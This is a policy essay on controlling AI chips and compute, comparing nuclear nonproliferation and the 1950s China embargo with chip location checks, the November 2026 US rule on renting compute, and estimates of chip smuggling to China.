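AI has no stable equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has for decades used as the approximate amount needed for a bomb. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, while the amount needed for any given ability keeps falling. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary models as companies train bigger ones, while a growing number of capable models fall below it as training becomes more efficient.

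Developers can also get around a threshold deliberately. A company could train a large model where no limit applied, keep it private, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stayed under the limit. Modifying an existing model is easier still, because it typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, that is less than 10^23 operations, which a hundred H200 chips running at full speed could perform in under two weeks. An absolute limit on what a country can build therefore gets harder to enforce every year, although a country with more chips may still stay ahead.

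Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, extra warheads added little, which helped them agree on reductions. Emery-Xu and colleagues say nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point, where further improvements add little. If each improvement remains valuable, both sides will still have reason to cheat, and a promise of restraint from one will give the other little assurance.

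### What the leading AI countries could offer

The closest thing to the reactors and fuel that the nuclear powers offered would be a reliable supply of chips or API access. Many countries would probably accept that, since they cannot build the most advanced models anyway.

China would have more reason to doubt the supply. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with American rules, and Washington banned it the following year. A Chinese government that cut its support for Huawei in return for foreign chips would be very vulnerable if Washington did the same again.

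Protection is harder to offer with AI than with nuclear weapons. The United States could promise to keep troops in South Korea, but it can hardly promise to defend China against American AI. Aarne and Petrie instead discuss adding a "guarantee processor" to AI chips, which would let a country prove how it had used the chips or commit to using them in particular ways. They list guarantees about the balance of power and national sovereignty among the possible uses. For example, two countries might agree to use only chips that would stop working on any training run above a set size.

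The equivalent of disarmament would be a promise by the United States to limit its own models. China would probably value this most, but it conflicts with Amodei's aim of a lead "as large as possible". The nuclear powers' promise to disarm was vague enough that they could put it off for more than fifty years, so China would have good reason to want numerical limits and dates.

### Whether chips are easier to control than uranium

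The best reply to Horowitz and Kahn is that suppliers can withhold chips fairly easily. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the physical infrastructure of AI may be more feasible to regulate than that of nuclear weapons, because its supply chain is so narrow. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, and all the makers of the most advanced chips relied on ASML's machines. Nuclear suppliers were more scattered in the 1970s, when at least seven countries could sell uranium or sensitive nuclear plants.

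If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Chinese companies own only about 7.5 percent of the world's AI computing power, even counting smuggled chips. Suppliers have evidently been able to withhold a lot of computing power from them, though Horowitz and Kahn cite large-scale smuggling as evidence that chip controls do not work.

Horowitz and Kahn's stronger point is that export controls can delay the spread of AI but cannot permanently stop it. A nuclear bomb will always need plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas China will need foreign chips only until it can make enough good ones itself.

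### Chips that report their location

Chips also have one advantage over uranium, which is that they can answer questions. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

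Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 2 milliseconds would show that the chip was no more than 300 kilometers away. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem closer. The main weakness is that the chip's key could be stolen. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for example by having a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

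Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). They could therefore distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one Johor warehouse from another. The system would also be cheap. Ansari cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers.

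The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify where their chips are (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

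Nvidia has not given a start date or explained exactly how the location checks will work. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, but that is less than 2 percent of the number Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it. Location checks would therefore help against diversion but not against remote access.

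Congress may soon require something similar. In early December, its leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would help officials find a smuggled chip but would not let them switch it off (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 requiring chips to confirm that they have a valid license before they can operate.

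### Chips that measure or limit their own use

Verifying a treaty would require knowing what chips are doing as well as where they are, and the technology for monitoring their use is much less mature. The table mostly follows Ansari's ratings from April 2026.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit data centers and count chips | Ready |
| Software estimates a chip's location from signal delays | Close to ready |
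| A chip securely counts its own operations | Needs research and development |
| A chip stops or slows down when its license expires | Needs research and development |
| A training run starts only if several governments approve it electronically | Speculative, with no prototype |

The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to tamper with them. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most half a percent of an H100's 80 billion. Each circuit would hold an allowance of computing that ran down with use, and the chip would stop working unless an authority renewed the allowance.

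Ansari cites an estimate that this kind of hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started in January 2027, it would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then China may be making far more of its own chips, and Washington could not force Huawei to include the circuits. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version of the guarantee processor. They think engineers could design and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

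Nvidia opposes remote off-switches. It said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). Other governments could also object that a switch controlled from Washington would give the United States power over their hospitals and banks as well as their AI labs. Such switches might make it easier to deny computing power to the target country but make other countries less willing to join the restrictions.

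China would also have to trust the chips before it could rely on them to check American behavior. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could design its own guarantee processor and that every chip could carry both, so that neither side could secretly control the result. They also propose thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would give a 63 percent chance of testing at least one, but with 100 the chance would be under 10 percent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defense against a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but a poor one against theft of a model's weights.

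### Which nuclear lessons survive

Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. That approach could work well for testing AI products or reporting accidents, where most countries gain from following the same rules. It would do much less to stop a government that expects to gain by breaking them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that managing that kind of competition may require explicit rewards and penalties. The nuclear regime has more experience with those than aviation does.

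Verdier's case for separate bargains still holds for AI, because it depends on countries having different stakes, whatever the technology. Brazil and Poland would probably accept chip controls in return for much smaller concessions than China would. Supplier coverage matters at least as much for chips as it did for uranium. The nuclear suppliers could recover from their disagreements in the 1970s and 1980s because countries still needed fissile material in 1992. If chip suppliers disagreed for fifteen years, China might no longer need them by the end.

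The suppliers also learned from Iraq to inspect a country's whole nuclear program, not just the items they had sold it. For AI, that would mean a register of all advanced chips, including Chinese ones, and checks on who was using them. The hardware would not have to be tamper-proof. A government with a good laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but Ansari thinks it could not practically alter thousands. As with nuclear inspections, it may be enough that large-scale cheating would leave evidence.

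Surprise also matters in inspections. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would accept "periodic on-site audits" as one way to comply. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit, and says nuclear inspectors guard against this by arriving at random or with very little notice. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately, without new hardware, if governments let them into the data centers.

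## Whether the target gets chips and computing power through other countries

Since 2022, Chinese firms have obtained chips and computing power through other countries. Some bought American chips from middlemen who smuggled them into China. Others rented computing power in foreign data centers, which most companies believed was legal until November 2026. The US government responded by extending its rules to more countries and more kinds of transactions, so a rule about exports to China now affects data centers in Japan and Brazil.

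### How the rule spread

The stated purpose of the October 2022 controls was to slow China's military modernization, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), but they also covered civilian buyers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that controls on the military alone would not work because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to give its armed forces the best commercial AI.

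A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the license requirement to 43 countries, by Mondaq's count, because Chinese buyers were bringing in chips through some of them. The same rule blocked purchases through Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it did not require a license for ordinary commercial renting of computing power, so Chinese firms could still rent it. BIS did warn suppliers about cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) says BIS would treat such training as a sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use, and might put the cloud company on the Entity List.

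The same announcement left companies unsure whether the 2023 requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad still applied, according to Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A year later, on May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that it did, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report. Legitimate data centers could keep using the chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

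The November 2026 rule finally covered rented computing power. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and WilmerHale takes their authorship as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

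BIS also loosened the controls for the United Arab Emirates in July 2026, and the November rule preserved the change. According to Legal 500, most chip shipments there need a license, but BIS presumes that it will approve them, and buyers on an approved list need no license. A country that worries Washington can therefore negotiate easier terms, much as some countries did under the nuclear regime.

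### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule creates two license requirements. One depends on whom a data center serves and applies worldwide. The other depends on the chips' destination country and applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The worldwide license requirement applies when a data center gives Chinese firms, or firms from other arms-embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. If a data center in Osaka rents a Chinese company 300 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which have 54,000 TPP each, the company has access to 16.2 million TPP. A seller who knows this needs a license to send the data center additional advanced chips, even if Japanese hospitals will use the new ones.

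"Knowledge" of a forbidden use includes awareness that it is highly probable. If a data center will not or cannot show who its customers are, the seller counts as knowing about a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The data center must also check who owns its customers, because BIS expects some Chinese companies to restructure or spin off units to avoid the rule, as the National Law Review explains. A Chinese company also cannot avoid the requirement by paying a foreign firm to rent the chips and train a model for it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

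The requirement also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data center in Germany starts renting more than the limit to Chinese firms, its operator needs a license, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centers that were already over the limit when the rule took effect on November 19 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. BIS will review applications case by case but has not said what it will consider. It won't be clear whether the rule will work as a ban or as a reporting system until BIS starts deciding applications.

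BIS chose the five countries because it thought chips sent there were more likely than usual to end up with forbidden users. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore import chips without a license, but WilmerHale notes that the worldwide requirement still applies. The company would need permission to rent large amounts of computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

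The worldwide requirement has one exception, for systems that only rank, filter or suggest products and content. ByteDance could rent as many chips as it liked to choose which videos people see, but it would lose the exception if it used the same chips to generate videos. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception spares much ordinary business, but it relies on someone knowing what a customer's chips are doing, which is difficult even for inspectors to tell.

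BIS also made it harder for foreign factories to manufacture advanced chips that Chinese companies designed. That change affected at least one friendly country, Israel. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. It now says that its 2023 rule already required a license if a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing power, and it urges companies that broke that requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. A company that had relied on BIS's older advice that renting was not an export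 would have good reason to challenge those claims in court.

### How much training the limit allows

The limit lets a data center rent some 750 H100s to Chinese firms. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second on sixteen-bit numbers. If a training run achieved 40 percent of that speed, which is realistic for a well-run cluster, in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) the chips would perform:

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

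That is four times the computation used to train BLOOM, a 2022 language model, and about three-quarters of that used to train DeepSeek-V3. The table shows how long 750 H100s would need for training runs of various sizes. The last row is the threshold above which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of private models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

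| Training run | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 5.8 × 10^23 | 22 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3 × 10^24 | just under 4 months |
| European Union's threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | about 13 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights | 10^26 | more than 10 years |

Training on eight-bit numbers could cut these times roughly in half, but 750 H100s would still be too few to train one of the largest models of 2026 in a reasonable time. The limit does allow many smaller jobs. In about four days, for example, a developer could use the chips to modify a model that had taken 10^25 operations to train. The developer could also use them to test new training methods or run a finished model for customers.

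The limit applies to each data center, or to several that share work "as a unified whole", and counts all their Chinese customers together. A Chinese lab could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers. If it connected them for a single training run, BIS would probably treat the data centers as linked. But if it used the chips in each data center for different experiments, it might have 7,500 H100s without any of the data centers needing a license. BIS would have trouble noticing, because no single operator would see the total.

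### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody keeps public records of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the total from known cases and from the market in China, where selling restricted chips is legal.

CNAS (2025) looked mainly at the market for smuggled chips. Online listings that gave stock information offered an average of about 1,200 restricted chips each when selling servers, and 400 when selling separate cards. Together, the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

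Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total in two ways. The first added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. It then lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents through the end of 2025.

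For the second method, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. For example, if 75 dealers sold 1,500 chips each, they would account for 112,500 chips. Epoch's median assumption is that dealers handle 82 percent of the trade, so the total would be about 137,000. Using ranges instead of single numbers, Epoch got a median of about 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. Combining the two methods gave 660,000.

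The table compares estimates in H100 equivalents. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made the third.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

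The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch took its assumptions about dealers largely from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical dealer sells, all the estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Epoch's first method depends less on CNAS, but it requires an estimate of what share of smuggling comes to light, which nobody knows. Epoch's median estimate is 25 percent, partly because investigators catch about that share of tax evasion, and its range runs from 10 to 80 percent. The low end implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also make up nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch's list, and neither has been through a trial. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia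 hardware to a front company. They explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million of it reached China.

Customs data provide separate evidence that fits with large shipments through Malaysia. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices Epoch uses for the two big cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 200,000 H100 equivalents. This does not prove smuggling, because customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as classifying the same goods differently.

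Smuggling on this scale weakened the ban considerably, since it supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by Epoch's median estimate. But the ban still limited China's access somewhat. The smuggled chips were only about 3 percent of the world's total, and Chinese buyers often paid one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price for them.

### How much computing power Chinese firms rent

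None of these estimates includes rented chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access may supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, which would add a third to the computing power China has at home.

Combining this with Epoch's figure gives a rough estimate of total leakage. If Chinese firms rent a quarter of their computing power and get a third of the rest from smuggled chips, the two routes together supply half of it. This is probably too high for late 2026, because Epoch's share is a year older and China has since been able to import H200s legally. It still suggests that renting had become about as important as smuggling, even though the early rules were mostly meant to control shipments.

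The rental market open to Chinese companies is huge. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. That is more than four times the computing power China had, including smuggled chips, at the end of 2025. Most customers are not Chinese, but China's biggest technology companies have used the market. In a November 2026 letter, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

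The November rule does not cover data centers in the United States, since a chip installed there has not been exported. It therefore leaves out most of the world's AI chips, even though it is meant to protect American technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese firms to rent from American ones.

The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by redefining exports to include remote access. If BIS then wrote rules under the law, cloud companies in the United States and abroad would have to check their customers or face civil and criminal penalties. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it had not become law by mid-November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027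 unless Congress passes it first.

The Chip Security Act would not help with renting, because its location and inventory checks cannot show that someone in Shanghai is using a chip in Malaysia.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has been central to the debate because it is accused of smuggling chips while also running a legal rental business. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites Bloomberg reporting that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. Bloomberg later described it as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

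The Department of Justice (2026) confirmed the main dates of the US investigation in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on November 17, 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company. The Department of Justice then took charge of a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed but said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump took office.

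On November 23, BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms, one of them a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, on the Entity List. BIS cited the risk of diversion. To list a company, officials must decide that it is acting against American security or foreign policy interests, but they do not have to prove a crime in court.

The claim that Megaspeed's chips reached China comes mainly from the press. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs but that Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch used the difference of 50,000 in its list of cases, but treated the number that went to China as very uncertain, with a lower bound of zero.

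The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed had legally provided Alibaba with computing power from Malaysia and that some of the servers later went to a company in Shanghai in violation of US rules (ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026)). If that is right, some of the servers were used in both routes, first rented out and then smuggled. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips.

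The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If the US government knew about the shipments and let them continue, adding more countries to the control list would have made little difference. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts complained that Commerce had still not explained why it took so long to blacklist Megaspeed (The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*).

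Singapore has conducted its own investigation since February 2025. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police are looking into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). In a related case, prosecutors charged Li Ming and others with fraud for allegedly misleading an American supplier about where its servers would go. The Wall Street Journal says Li was closely involved with Megaspeed, but the charges do not name the company, and his trial has not ended. Singapore can prosecute a buyer for lying to a supplier, but it would have no such case against one that openly said it would rent its chips to Alibaba.

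### Whether the leaks can be closed without licensing every export

Critics of a targeted restriction can point out that each version of the rule lasted only until buyers found another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review. The November rule now covers all four, and BIS has already said it may add more.

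The worldwide requirement is harder to escape because it applies wherever a Chinese company rents computing. If the company moves its rented computing from Johor to Mumbai, the new data center needs permission for the same amount of use. BIS does not have to predict where the business will go next or license every export to catch the move.

Zhipu AI's delays and the spare capacity in Asian data centers suggest that the rule had some effect. But both reports come from the first weeks, when data centers were probably cautious about a rule they did not yet understand. A better test will come after the February deadline. If BIS licenses most of the existing arrangements, or Chinese firms move to data centers in the United States, the spare capacity will be weak evidence that the rule worked.

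Smuggling may be harder to stop than renting. If most smuggled chips pass through a few large companies, as Epoch's list of known cases suggests, BIS could stop much of the smuggling by checking the biggest buyers in countries with a high risk of diversion. But big schemes are more likely to get caught, so the list probably exaggerates their share. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, many of them selling dozens of chips a month. A license requirement for Malaysia would do little to stop a reseller who buys two servers at a time in Germany. A worldwide requirement might not stop that reseller either if it exempted small orders, as the AI Diffusion Rule did. Location checks would help more because they apply to the chip, whoever bought it.

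Any of these fixes will need help from governments that did not choose the policy. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or other measures. Such threats may produce new laws, but reluctant governments might enforce them badly, as in Verdier's model.

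Singapore has offered more limited participation. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that his government would not enforce American controls but was working on a way to share information so that Washington could enforce them itself (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). He also said that Singapore did not fully know where the chips ended up, and that it had asked Washington for information about Megaspeed but "not all of it was forthcoming".

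## The stricter embargo on China in the 1950s

From 1952 to 1957, the United States and its allies refused to sell China many goods that they would sell to the Soviet Union. These extra banned goods became known as the China differential. American officials assessed the policy while it was in force, and their declassified reports are the best record of a restriction that covered one country but let its neighbor buy the same goods.

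### Two committees and two lists

The Western allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which began work in January 1950. CoCom probably rested on a gentlemen's agreement, according to *Technology and East-West Trade*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, and it could not punish a member that ignored them.

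CoCom put civilian goods with military uses on three lists. Its members banned sales of List I goods to the Soviet bloc, capped the quantities of List II goods, and sold List III goods but kept track of who used them. In September 1952, while Chinese troops were fighting in the Korean War, the members set up a second committee, ChinCom, to deal with China. They banned sales to China of goods on all three lists and on a separate China Special List. By 1957 the members were the United States, Canada, Japan, Turkey and 11 European countries.

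Japan had to accept tighter limits than the other allies. According to *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1952), a State Department telegram, Japan also agreed to embargo everything on the American government's own security lists, plus further items the two governments would choose together.

The gap between the rules on exports to the Soviet Union and those on exports to China grew after the Korean War ended. By OTA's count, CoCom cut its embargo list from 265 items in March 1954 to 170 in August, but its members did not relax the China rules to match.

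A member could still sell China an embargoed item through an exceptions procedure, and the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) describes two versions. A government had to consult the other members before selling most goods on the three lists, and show that it was getting something adequate in return. It only had to notify them afterward for items on the China Special List and a few others.

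### What the embargo cost, and who paid

In December 1955, the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Differential International Trade Controls on Communist China* concluded that Western countries could not effectively deny China goods that they let the Soviet bloc buy. A Belgian mill could sell steel to a buyer in Poland, who could then ship it to China. In 1954, more than 100,000 tons of controlled Western goods reached China through European ports in the Soviet bloc, including over a quarter of China's iron and steel imports that year.

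The differential did make trade more expensive. Western ships could not carry embargoed goods to China, even from the Soviet bloc. The bloc had few ships, so it sent a lot of freight, especially crude oil, thousands of miles overland. The table gives the CIA's estimates of the extra costs in 1955, in millions of dollars.

| | Transport | Higher prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29–35 | 8 | 37–43 |
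| Soviet Union | 48–67 | – | 48–67 |
| Its European satellites | 5–9 | – | 5–9 |
| All | 82–111 | 8 | 90–119 |

The Soviet Union and its satellites together paid $53–76 million, about three-fifths of the total, so the countries on the route bore more of the cost than China did. This suited the United States, which was also trying to weaken the Soviet Union.

Very little of this cost came from diverting Western goods. Unloading them at European bloc ports and reloading them for China added about $2 million to China's bill, or no more than about $20 a ton if the tonnage was close to that of 1954. Most of the rest came from the ban on using Western ships.

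The $37–43 million cost to China equaled about a tenth of its 1955 imports from non-communist countries, including the CIA's estimate of unrecorded trade. The CIA expected the cost to fall as the bloc acquired more ships and China found other suppliers. The premium China paid for embargoed goods had already dropped from $20–25 million in 1954 to $8 million, mainly because China had stopped overpaying Ceylon for rubber. The agency thought the extra restrictions on China would not appreciably slow its industrialization over the long run.

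The same report estimated that America's ban on Chinese imports and its limits on sending money to China cost China about $100 million in 1955, more than twice as much as the differential. China could find another seller of steel much more easily than it could replace the American market.

The CIA's conclusion undercut a policy that its own government was defending, which makes it more believable. But it concerned the Chinese economy as a whole, and a control can do little to an economy while seriously delaying one weapons program. The agency acknowledged that delays in getting high-priority goods had hurt production, though it thought only slightly. It also recognized that some goods were harder to divert than others. Its item-by-item review, *Individual Items on Chincom Differential Trade Control Lists*, included extreme scarcity in the Soviet bloc among its criteria. The Soviet Union would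 presumably have been slower to pass on something it badly needed itself.

### How the allies wore the embargo down

The United States banned all its trade with China. That trade fell from $191 million in 1950 to $25 million in 1952 and was negligible afterward. American companies therefore had no sales to China left to lose, while the other ChinCom countries' recorded exports to China rose from $80 million in 1954 to $202 million in 1956.

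Britain, Japan, France and West Germany pressed hardest for change, largely because their companies wanted more business. Norway, Denmark and Portugal joined them in arguing on principle that the same standards should apply to China as to the Soviet bloc in Europe.

China added to the pressure by withholding coal and iron ore from Japan to push the Japanese government into dropping the controls. It had also deliberately bought rubber in more expensive markets outside ChinCom. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament in April 1957 that even within the Commonwealth, some governments had no strategic controls on trade with China (Hansard, 1957).

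The exceptions procedure had weakened the embargo before any member left. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*, put the exceptions at $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. The 1956 figure equaled nearly two-fifths of the ChinCom countries' recorded exports to China. In the second half of 1956, governments mostly used the version of the procedure that let them sell first and report later. China's recorded imports of metals and machinery doubled that year to about $40 million, although the embargo list had hardly changed.

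Washington could do less about this than a few years earlier. The Battle Act allowed it to cut off aid to countries that sold restricted goods to communist states, but it never did so. American aid to Western Europe fell from $6.3 billion in 1949 to $2 billion in 1955, the first year it was worth less than Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe.

### Britain's exit

In April 1957, the British ambassador in Washington warned in a letter (Caccia, in *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary*) that more than 100 members of Parliament from both sides of the House had backed a motion against the China embargo. Britain wanted to end the differential with a single list, but he rejected doing so by adding goods from the Chinese list to the Soviet one.

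The United States offered that month to lift controls on many items if its allies would tighten controls on the others. It also wanted stricter limits on exceptions, according to The Press' *U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban* (1957). When a French diplomat asked whether Washington would also relax its own total embargo, an American official replied that the offer was an accommodation to partners and would not change American policy (State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations, Department of State, Washington, April 17, 1957* (1957)).

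ChinCom began discussing the offer on May 7. France instead proposed ending the differential within six months to a year, but neither plan won unanimous support. On May 21, a small group of other delegates suggested a compromise, and two days later the United States and a majority of members accepted it. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal refused, while Japan and Canada reserved their positions.

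By then, British politicians had lost patience with the distinction between China and Russia. Members of Parliament called it "ludicrous" and "illogical" on May 20, according to Hansard. A newspaper correspondent quoted in The Press' *Trade With China* (1957) said the government found it farcical that goods could go to Russia but not to China. The leakage through Poland helped the commercial lobby, because British manufacturers could reasonably complain that they were losing orders to a rule that did not keep the goods from China.

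On May 30, Foreign Secretary Selwyn Lloyd told the House of Commons that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. Goods banned for both would stay banned. Of the goods banned only for China, some would move to the lists for quantity limits or monitoring, and others would be free of controls. Lloyd expected most of the other members to follow (Hansard).

The CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations* had noted an earlier British threat to act alone but expressed doubt that Britain would take such an "extreme step". When Britain did, the United States hardly reacted. President Eisenhower said publicly on June 5 that he saw little advantage in the differential. Macmillan thanked him for helping to keep things quiet and observed that the split had caused little trouble in Congress or the press (Macmillan, in *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*).

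The CIA estimated on June 17, 1957, that relaxing the China controls to the Soviet level would save China about $35 million a year but would not greatly increase the range of goods it could get, since most of them were already arriving through other countries. The gain could reach $190 million, but only if the allies also lifted their shipping controls, the United States relaxed its own embargo, and China resumed full trade with Japan. The United States therefore lost a common policy with its allies that month, but the change did little to reduce the actual denial of goods to China.

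### A second attempt in 1969

The allies introduced another China differential in 1969, this time to hinder Chinese nuclear weapons testing. CoCom made it easier to license 42 items for the Soviet Union but halted the procedure for China (Gong 2025, *Computers for China*). By then China and the Soviet Union were enemies, so the Soviet Union was unlikely to pass the goods on to China as it had in the 1950s, when this was the main way around the embargo.

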